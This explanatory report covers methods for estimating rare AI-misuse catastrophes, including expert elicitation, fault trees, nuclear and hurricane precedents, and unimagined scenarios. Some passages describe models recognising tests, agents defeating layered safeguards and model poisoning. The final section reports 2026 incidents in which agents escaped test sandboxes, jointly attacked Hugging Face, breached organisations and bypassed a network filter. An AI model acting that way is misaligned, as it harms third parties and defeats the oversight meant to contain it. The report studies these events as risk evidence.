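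An expert is well calibrated if the truth falls below their low value 5% of the time, above their high value 5% of the time, and in each of the two intervals between 45% of the time. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from this pattern by chance at least as much as the actual expert did. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off.

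Experts cannot gain weight simply by giving narrow ranges. In a hypothetical example, two experts each answer ten test questions. For the first, one true value falls below the range, one above it, and four in each of the two intervals inside it, which gives a calibration score of about 0.83. For the second, two true values fall below the range, three above it, and five inside it, which gives a score of about 0.014. Even if the second expert's information score were twice as high because of narrower ranges, the first would still get about 30 times as much weight.

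Cooke and colleagues tested the method on 49 studies conducted since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's questions and scored the resulting forecasts on the rest. Weighted forecasts had a better combined score than equally weighted ones in 42 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, as the weighted forecasts had a slightly lower average calibration score (0.43, compared with 0.54). Randomly shuffling the experts' answers also showed that the differences between experts were too large to be luck.

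Most of the improvement in accuracy seems to come from asking experts for ranges rather than from weighting their answers. When the analysts averaged the experts' middle values, the typical error was 65% larger than with the best version of Cooke's weights and 46% larger than with combined distributions in which every expert counted equally. Equal weighting produced errors only about 13% larger than Cooke's weights. Even this difference may overstate the benefit of weighting, because the comparison used the same questions that had set the weights, and Cooke was testing his own method.

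For AI misuse, an organiser could test experts by asking them to predict the results of unpublished uplift studies or the number of incidents in the next quarter. Their answers would show whether their ranges are well calibrated, but not who can foresee an attack unlike any before it. Weighting experts by their test results also takes considerable work, and the main studies of AI risk have reported medians in which every respondent counts equally.

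### From laboratory skills to expected deaths

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, has published two studies that use experts to turn a test result into an estimate of harm. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) covers only lone attackers and very small groups who try to cause an epidemic. Righetti multiplied six factors: the number of people with a given education, the share with the necessary laboratory skills, the share who would not be stopped beforehand, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths that would result.

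He then supposed that a controlled trial had found that AI increased the share of science graduates with those skills by ten percentage points, and that an expert panel had judged AI's help with planning satisfactory. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90% ranges, and none of the figures account for new safeguards.

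| | Without the assumed AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

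Righetti estimates that the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but that the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people have less training than the existing ones, and he considers them less likely to try. But he assumes that AI doubles the share of them who would. With his central values, this assumption accounts for about two fifths of the risk in the AI scenario, and no laboratory trial could confirm it. Righetti lists the rate at which people turn to such attacks among the points with the weakest evidence.

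The published estimate of 2,000 expected deaths a year is probably too low as an average, because it is the median of his simulations. As with the ransomware losses earlier, the average is higher. A 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, his central figure, comes to 3,750 deaths a year. Comparing the risk with the cost of safeguards requires the average.

The reviewers spent about five hours each on the task, saw a summary of one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. They could also reject the result implied by their own six factors, and several did. Some of their ranges did not overlap. The uncertainty grew at each stage, from a factor of about ten for the number of capable people to about a thousand for deaths. The reviewers' medians were close to Righetti's, but they had read his estimates and reasons before giving their own, so the agreement is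 weaker support than it appears. The study's web page, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, presents an increase from 0.1% to 0.6% as the author's own conclusion, but in the full report those figures are the reviewers' medians.

A larger survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, avoided that kind of anchoring. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters to directly estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. In a related scenario, in which AI let half of non-experts make an influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented jailbreaks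 and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The survey covered more kinds of epidemic than Righetti's model, so its higher baseline does not contradict his.

### The damage from AI-enabled worms

In GovAI's second study, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) consider worms (malicious programs that spread between computers on their own) that destroy or encrypt data. They estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively. No others have reached $1 billion since 2009, which suggests a historical average on the order of $1 billion a year.

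The two researchers asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop, within three months, the most powerful class of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). They assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. They tested the questions in two rounds, then invited 33 people and paid respondents about $700 each. In the summer of 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cyber security experts replied, though two of the experts completed only a shorter version. Only four experts took part in a second survey that winter.

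The respondents estimated how able and how willing each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to leading states, would be to release a worm. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a class attacks in a given year. If these chances were 10% for one class, 20% for another and zero for the rest, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Halstead and Righetti supplied the damage estimate themselves, a range of $1 billion to $150 billion. By this method, the assumed AI capability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The top of each group's 90% range is ten to a hundred times the bottom.

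The respondents also estimated the risk directly. The table shows their medians for 2026. The baseline probabilities are approximate because they were calculated from the relative increases in the study.

| | Baseline | With the assumed AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
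| Expected damage from all worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all worms, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline damage figures implausible because they are about ten times the historical average. The answers about probability imply far less damage, about $2.4 billion a year for the experts and $1 billion for the superforecasters. The difference probably arises from very small probabilities. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage in 2026. That answer alone adds about $1 billion to $9.5 billion to the expected damage. Few people can tell whether they think a chance is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, but here the choice could change the total by billions of dollars.

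The relative increase is steadier, between two and five times on all the direct questions. The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about where the danger would come from, particularly how willing states would be to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. They also disagreed about how much safeguards would help. The respondents never discussed their answers with each other, so some of these differences may be misunderstandings that discussion would have cleared up. Groups had as few as four experts, so one person changing their mind could noticeably shift the median.

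### Many small questions or one large one

In a public exchange about SaferAI's cyber models, a critic questioned whether experts should estimate dozens of small factors. He expected better results from describing a new AI model to experts in detail and asking them how much harm it would do in a year. Experts answering that question can account for responses that SaferAI's models leave out, such as more criminals joining in if attacks are profitable, better defences, or governments intervening if losses grow.

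SaferAI found that experts agreed more easily on narrow questions. The critic thought this was a bad reason to prefer such questions. He argued that if experts agree on every factor but not on the total, they must disagree about how the factors fit together, and the organiser has settled that disagreement by choosing the model. He still wanted experts to explain their forecasts, using their own small models if they liked, so that others could check the reasoning.

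SaferAI's researchers said that experts found narrow questions easier to reason about. When experts answer a broad question, each may be imagining a different attack, so nobody can tell whether they actually disagree about the facts. A single overall estimate also doesn't show which step of an attack contributes most to the risk. In support, the researchers cited three older works that a standard textbook, *Uncertain Judgements*, treats as evidence that people estimate better when they break a problem into parts: O'Hagan (1988), Wright and colleagues (1994) and Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996). They acknowledged that these findings might not apply to AI risk, and that combining the parts could lose any accuracy gained from the narrow questions.

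Splitting a risk into factors can make an expert's estimate better or worse, depending on how the errors in the factors are related. Suppose an expert can estimate each of four factors to within a factor of two. The product is then accurate to within a factor of four if the errors are independent, but only to within a factor of 16 if they all have the same cause. An expert who could estimate the product directly to within a factor of eight would do better to use the four factors if the errors are independent, and the direct estimate if they share a cause.

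Halstead and Righetti used both methods for this reason. They chose a model with few factors, citing evidence that simple models usually forecast at least as well as complex ones when data is sparse. In their view, a direct estimate can also expose a badly built model, because a large gap between the two results suggests that the experts do not accept the model's structure. This check works only if the direct estimate is reasonable, and their respondents' baseline figures for total damage show that it may not be.

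A fair test would compare both methods on quantities that someone will soon measure. An organiser could randomly divide a large group of experts in two, give both halves the same information, and ask one half to estimate the total and the other to estimate its parts. One suitable quantity is the annual loss from cyber crime that Americans report to the FBI, which was nearly $21 billion in 2025 and can be split into the number of complaints and the average loss. The test would need many such quantities, because either method could do better on a single quantity by chance. SaferAI wants to use both methods in future but has not had the time or money to do so. Even a clear result would apply mainly to frequent crimes, and a developer would have to assume that it also held for rare disasters.

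### How likely people think an AI catastrophe is

For the largest harms, almost all published figures are direct estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. Assuming slow progress, with AI only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming AI could match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave 1%, 5% and 10% for the same dates.

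The forecasters gave much higher probabilities to smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Some experts doubted that a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

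In September 2026, far more people learned what some AI researchers privately believe. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly supported him and gave his own estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed Hubinger's estimate alongside earlier figures from other prominent people. The table adds the estimates from the institute's panel.

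| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the panel, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% |
| Median expert on the panel, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Next ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Human extinction caused by AI | Not given | 10% to 20% |
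| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | AI catastrophe, not defined further | Not given | Up to 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | 25% |

Several of these figures are similar but measure different things. A 10% chance by 2100 is about one in 700 per year if the risk is constant, whereas a 10% chance within ten years is about one in 95 per year. The outcome Hubinger considered is also much worse than the panel's. Even with rapid progress, the median expert's figure for the panel's less severe disaster in ten years' time would be between 1% and 5%. Amodei's 25% cannot be compared with the others because it may include outcomes in which nobody dies.

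The people who gave personal estimates were not asked a common question and did not state a range. Hubinger knows far more about Anthropic's systems than most panel members do. But people who think AI is very dangerous may also be more likely to work on making it safe, so safety researchers are not a random sample of informed people. Axios noted that a figure of 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty. People outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft manufacturer give the same odds of a crash. A developer that published such a number without saying which meaning it intended would probably mislead one of these audiences.

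### The forecasters' record on AI

So far, forecasters have tended to expect dangerous capabilities too late. In the biosecurity survey, most participants thought AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025. In the worm study, the median expert expected the assumed hacking capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. After Anthropic developed its Claude Mythos model in 2026, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates now looked conservative. They had not examined the model closely, but found it difficult to rule out that a version without safeguards would have this capability.

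If experts misjudge when an AI capability will arrive, their risk estimates will be off too. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an epidemic in a given year at 0.3% without a certain capability and 1.5% with it, and sees a 10% chance that the capability will exist by then. The overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 1.5%, or 0.42%. If the capability arrives early, the expert should raise the estimate to 1.5%. A developer that relies on an old survey should therefore use the survey's estimate for the AI that now exists, not its baseline.

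The 1.5% estimate could be wrong too. Experts who expected a model to pass the virology test in the 2030s may have imagined one that was also better at everything else. If a model passes earlier without those other abilities, the estimate may be too high. Nobody can check this from the test result, and a forecast that depends on an event cannot be scored if the event does not happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute has made some forecasts that can be checked against later events. Its median expert predicted that losses reported to the FBI would reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progressed slowly and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly. The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access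 to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this as a restriction on initial release because both models were already public.

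## Estimating catastrophes that are rare or have never happened

No AI model is known to have caused a disaster with 1,000 or more deaths, but this record is weak evidence that a developer's models are safe.

### What a clean record can support

Suppose catastrophes happen independently of one another at an average rate of λ per year. The chance of having none in n years is exp(−λn). Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the rate:

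exp(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the annual rate is about 3 ÷ n. If the true rate were higher, a record of n years without a catastrophe would have less than a 5% chance. Five developers that have each trained frontier models for four years have 20 developer-years between them. If none has had a catastrophe, the bound is 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15 per developer-year, which is about one catastrophe per developer every seven years. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 per developer-year would take about 30,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 6,000 years for the five developers.

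Most people doubt that the rate is as high as 0.15, but they base that doubt on evidence other than the record. If an analyst initially considers rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 per developer-year equally plausible, 20 developer-years without a catastrophe should lower their confidence in the higher rate only from 50% to 45%.

Both calculations assume a constant rate, which makes the record seem more reassuring than it is. Years in which developers offered only chatbots provide little evidence about the danger from agents that can write and run software on their own.

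### Fault trees and event trees

American nuclear engineers had the same problem in the early 1970s. They had no record of meltdowns at the kind of large reactor utilities were building, but they had records of failed pumps, valves and generators. They used two kinds of diagram to estimate the probability of a meltdown from these ordinary failures. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a power cut, and branches according to whether each safeguard works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safeguard and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

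Imagine a reactor that needs electricity to cool its core. If the grid fails, either of two diesel generators can supply enough power. Each generator fails to start 2% of the time, and there is a 0.1% chance that a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, disables both. The fault tree for a complete loss of emergency power gives:

0.02 × 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.0014

The plant loses its grid connection once every ten years on average. If emergency power fails too, there is a 10% chance that the grid does not return before the core overheats. The event tree has three branches:

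| Emergency power | Grid returns in time | Result | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Makes no difference | Safe | Once in 10 years |
| Fails | Yes | Safe | Once in 7,900 years |
| Fails | No | Core damage | Once in 71,000 years |

Engineers could estimate every number in this example within a few years, even though core damage once in 71,000 years is too rare to check by observation. An analyst who overlooked the contaminated fuel would estimate core damage at once in 250,000 years, because this shared cause, though rare, accounts for more than two thirds of the risk.

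### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of reactor accidents to help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for such accidents. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work. His team analysed two reactors in detail and estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final report, WASH-1400, in October 1975.

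The NRC presented the results with great confidence. In its press release, it put the chance of someone living near a plant being fatally injured in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. It also said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), soon challenged these claims. After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the report's executive summary, the NRC appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. The NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement of the group's findings (Hendrie, 1979). The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it considered the stated margins of error "greatly understated". It blamed sparse data, doubtful statistics and the study's inability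 to quantify failures with a common cause, such as the contaminated fuel in the example. It also found that the report was so unclear that outside experts had struggled to review it, and that Rasmussen's staff had evaded some of their valid criticisms.

In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable, but it did not abandon the method. The review group had called fault and event trees the best tool available when combined with adequate data. Harold Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* that the NRC should use such trees much more widely to find the weakest points in reactors.

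The NRC's new instructions allowed its staff to use the method to rank accident sequences and compare designs, but not to calculate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail unless they had adequate data. When comparing nuclear power with other dangers, staff had to mention how hard it is to be confident in estimates "well below the values set by experience". A developer faces the same difficulty if it claims a risk of 1 in 10,000 based on 20 developer-years without a catastrophe.

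The nuclear industry thought the review was too harsh. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the utilities' research institute, argued that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic and, if too optimistic, were off by a factor of less than four. The withdrawal also changed few decisions. A staff survey circulated by Stephen Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer and not the physicist, found many mentions of WASH-1400 but only three cases that needed reconsideration. The survey also acknowledged that most NRC correspondence about the study's results had not properly explained their uncertainty.

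### Three Mile Island and the value of near misses

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and cooling water escaped. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. If the WASH-1400 estimate of 1 meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 2%. If the true rate was 1 per 1,000, the chance was 33%. The accident was therefore about 17 times as likely under the higher rate, which is considerable evidence against the study's figure, though not proof.

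The study's description of how accidents happen proved more accurate. Safety rules had focused on a sudden break in a reactor's largest pipes, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak that operators made worse. The NRC had been right to keep using the method to find weaknesses while distrusting its estimate of total risk.

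There had also been a warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators there likewise cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. Because there was no meltdown, a count of meltdowns would leave out this incident.

The NRC has since studied such near misses systematically, under the name of accident precursors. Its analysts enter the failures that actually happened into an event tree and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed as well. Suppose that 500 reactor-years pass without a meltdown but with 20 near misses. In 15 of them, the chance of a meltdown was 1 in 1,000. In four it was 1 in 100, and in one it was 1 in 10:

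15 × 0.001 + 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.155

0.155 ÷ 500 = 0.00031 per reactor-year

The clean record alone would show only that the rate was probably below 1 in 167. The near misses suggest a rate of about 1 in 3,200. Nearly two thirds of that comes from a single event, so the regulator knows to look there first.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on the event trees behind it. The NRC's first precursor study, published in 1982, estimated the rate of severe core damage during the 1970s at between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 200 per reactor-year. Industry reviewers who examined the same events considered that far too high, because they judged the remaining safeguards more likely to work.

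### How insurers came to model hurricanes

Insurers adopted similar methods after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992. Until then, most had based hurricane premiums on their claims from recent decades. Few strong hurricanes had hit Florida in that time, while people had built many new houses along its coast. Andrew caused about $15 billion in insured losses, roughly twice what many insurers had considered the worst case, and about a dozen insurers failed.

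When Hurricane Andrew struck, a few small firms were already selling computer models of catastrophes. Within hours, one of them, AIR, estimated that losses could exceed $13 billion. Many insurers dismissed the estimate until the claims came in. Credit-rating agencies and reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, then began to expect modelled estimates, which made it hard for insurers to do without them.

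A hurricane model has three components. The hazard component generates thousands of artificial years of storms consistent with weather records and physics, and calculates the wind speed at each insured address. The vulnerability component converts wind speed into damage for each type of building. The financial component then applies the terms of each policy.

For example, a 120 mph wind might typically destroy 10% of the value of a $300,000 house. If the owner pays the first $6,000, the insurer pays $24,000. A 150 mph wind might destroy 40%, and the insurer would pay $114,000, almost five times as much for a wind that is a quarter faster. The model adds up the payments for every house in a storm's path, so it accounts for one storm damaging thousands of houses at once. If it simulates 10,000 years and ranks them by loss, the loss in the 100th worst year is the amount the insurer should expect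 to exceed about once a century.

An insurer can estimate losses from a direct hit on Miami without having seen one, because each component of the estimate has its own evidence. Weather records include many storms that missed the cities, engineers have examined thousands of damaged buildings, and the insurer knows the terms of its own policies. For AI misuse, uplift studies could supply the vulnerability component, since they measure how much more an attacker can do with a model's help. The hazard component is much harder to replace, because there is no long record of attempted biological attacks from which to simulate thousands of years, and attackers, unlike storms, can adapt to avoid the strongest defenses.

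### When the model itself is wrong

Hurricane models can also leave out something important. When levees broke in New Orleans in 2005, the flooding was far worse than modelling firms had allowed for, and their first estimates of the losses from Hurricane Katrina were too low. A model's estimate cannot include the chance that the model has left something out. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that for very rare catastrophes, this chance can matter more than the calculated probability of the catastrophe.

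Their argument starts from a basic rule of probability:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the reasoning is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

A risk assessment supplies only the first of these four quantities. Suppose it calculates a risk of 1 in a million, there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

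The risk is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the calculated figure from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion would barely change the total.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

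Particle physics offers a closer parallel for estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, physicists calculated that the chance that it would produce a form of matter that could consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the physicists' argument. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk.

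The safety case turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions in space. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone asking how dangerous such collisions are must live on a planet that survived, whatever the danger. They repaired the argument and still found the risk tiny. The same gap affects any argument that something is unlikely to cause human extinction because it has not done so before.

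Uncertainty could also make the true risk lower than the calculated one, but a risk of 1 in a million can rise by far more than it can fall. The 1% risk assumed if the reasoning is flawed is harder to defend. If it were 1 in 100,000 instead, the total would be only about 1.1 in a million. Ord and colleagues admit that few people would claim to know this quantity, so their formula is more useful for exposing overconfidence than for producing a replacement figure.

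The best remedy is to use independent arguments. If two separate arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk in the example falls to about 2 in a million. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva used three separate arguments against the danger from black holes. In one of them, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), they cited probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. No fallible chain of reasoning can justify a figure that low.

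An AI developer's reasoning is much more likely to be flawed than a physicist's. If a developer calculates a risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 10% chance that its reasoning is flawed and the risk would then be 1%, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000, which would take 30,000 developer-years without a catastrophe to support. A second team could reduce the chance of a flaw, but not by much if it relied on the same tests and beliefs about how models behave.

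### Why a frontier model is harder to assess than a reactor

Engineers design a reactor part by part, so they can estimate how often each part fails. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers improve, without designing the result in detail. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers therefore lack a blueprint from which to predict the model's behaviour. They also found that nuclear power, aviation, finance and other mature industries always supplement probabilities with fixed requirements meant to rule out the worst events. Developers can't yet guarantee that the models themselves will meet such requirements.

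Unlike pumps, some AI models can also recognise a test and adapt to it, so a low failure rate in testing may not hold in use. Utilities run a reactor for decades, but developers may replace a frontier model within months, before they have collected enough data to estimate how often it fails.

The most serious difference is that an AI agent may look for ways around its safeguards. Suppose three safeguards each stop 99% of an agent's attempts to reach the open internet. If they fail independently, one attempt in a million gets past all three. But an agent skilled enough to get past the first may have a 50% chance against each of the others, in which case 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 400, attempts succeed. Like the contaminated fuel, the agent's skill makes the safeguards more likely to fail together, and that skill improves with each new version.

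Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They keep the trees but replace the parts of a machine with four categories: a model's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life it could harm. For each aspect listed in a category, assessors ask what harm would become possible if that aspect alone rose to its highest plausible level. The harm could come from a model succeeding at something dangerous or failing at something useful.

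The assessors then trace each path in both directions. For example, they might work forwards from skill at finding software flaws to a regional power cut, as in an event tree, and backwards from mass manipulation to the knowledge a model would need to achieve it, as in a fault tree. They estimate the probability of each step from whatever evidence exists. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, for instance, that figure is partial evidence for one step.

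Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose a likelihood band rather than an exact probability. There are nine bands, ranging from above 1 in 10 to below 1 in a trillion. Assessors also choose one of six severity levels, and a spreadsheet converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. When assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning, revise their estimates, and use the highest one that remains.

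The broad bands reflect how little anyone knows, but the conversion table is a risk matrix with the faults Cox described. The spreadsheet also uses the highest risk level among a model's scenarios instead of adding up their risks. A model with one scenario at 1 in 1,000 would get the same overall rating as a model with ten separate ones, although a catastrophe is almost ten times as likely with the second. Choosing the highest estimate is sensible for deciding what to investigate, but it would overstate the expected loss.

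Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that different teams may not reproduce each other's results, that people struggle to tell very small probabilities apart, and that a thorough assessment takes a lot of expert time. Their spreadsheet was still in early user testing when they described it. The parts of the method closest to nuclear practice are likely to work best on the systems around a model, such as network filters, access controls and alarms, because engineers understand these and can test them separately.

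### Scenarios that nobody has imagined

A tree can only include events that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based on past losses covers only the first group. Suppose AI incidents costing $100 million each happen once every two years, and people have also imagined a $20 billion disaster with a 1% chance per year. Past incidents alone give an expected loss of $50 million a year. Including the imagined disaster raises it to $250 million, which still leaves out any catastrophe that nobody has imagined.

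Carpenter and colleagues propose a permanent process for identifying catastrophes that no one has yet imagined. One team writes detailed scenarios, including what causes each disaster and what might limit it. An independent team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each scenario, so that the people who write a scenario don't also judge how likely it is. Decision-makers then combine the estimates, and the cycle begins again.

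The method has a precedent in terrorism insurance. In 2024, the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, which makes losses much easier to calculate. But the insurers didn't have to estimate how likely the attack was, so the precedent supports only the easier half of the proposal, estimating losses.

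Detail can also mislead. A story in which a model causes an epidemic by deceiving its testers, stealing money and then hiring a laboratory may feel more convincing than the bare claim that a model causes an epidemic. But the story must be less likely, because every added detail could turn out differently. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to correct for this and to reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency. That depends on underwriters being able to judge events with no history, and the forecasting record in the previous section gives little reason for confidence that they can.

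An organiser can roughly estimate how many scenarios remain unimagined with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams work separately, each writes 20 scenarios, and 10 appear on both lists. Each team has found half of the other's scenarios, which suggests about 40 in total. Together the teams have found 30, so about 10 are missing. These estimates are probably too low, because both teams will have found the scenarios that are easier to think of. Collman and colleagues suggest that developers put a number on unforeseen dangers, and this method would provide at least some evidence for that number.

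### Whether such uncertainty has a usable probability

Gen Re, a reinsurer, doubts that anyone can put a meaningful probability on the largest AI and cyber losses. It draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which has a known probability, and uncertainty, which does not. If an urn holds one amber marble and 19 blue ones, the chance of drawing amber is 1 in 20, so a bet on it has a fair price. Gen Re argues that there is no fair price if the proportions of the 20 marbles are unknown.

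For example, an insurer might have 10,000 cyber policies, 4,000 of them held by companies that use the same AI coding assistant. If someone poisoned the model behind the assistant so that it inserted hidden flaws into the companies' software, all 4,000 could claim at once. No insurer has seen this happen, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its frequency. The insurer can still calculate the most it would have to pay, which is $8 billion if each policy has a $2 million limit. It can reduce that maximum by writing lower limits into its contracts.

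This is a good solution for an insurer, which can cap its payouts by contract, but deaths in an epidemic have no such cap. A developer deciding whether to release a model also has to take some position on the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against its launch in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When doing nothing is also a choice, decision-makers have to use experts' rough and disputed probabilities.

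A very rough probability can sometimes settle a decision, as it did for the manufacturer's login checks. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. At $50 million a year, it is worth buying on average if the annual chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000. If credible estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, they fall on both sides of that threshold and don't settle the decision. At $400,000 a year, the threshold drops to 1 in 125,000, so every estimate in the range justifies buying the safeguard. Rough estimates therefore work well for cheap safeguards but much less well for deciding whether to release a model, where both the benefits and the possible harm are enormous.

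### The 2026 escapes as near-miss data

AI developers now have their own near misses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. In September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

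The July attack was a real break-in for Hugging Face. It was a near miss only in relation to something worse, such as agents shutting down a hospital network, and an analyst has to specify which larger disaster they mean. The analyst also has to decide how many events to count, which here is one, because the 700 agents were in contact and took part in the same attack.

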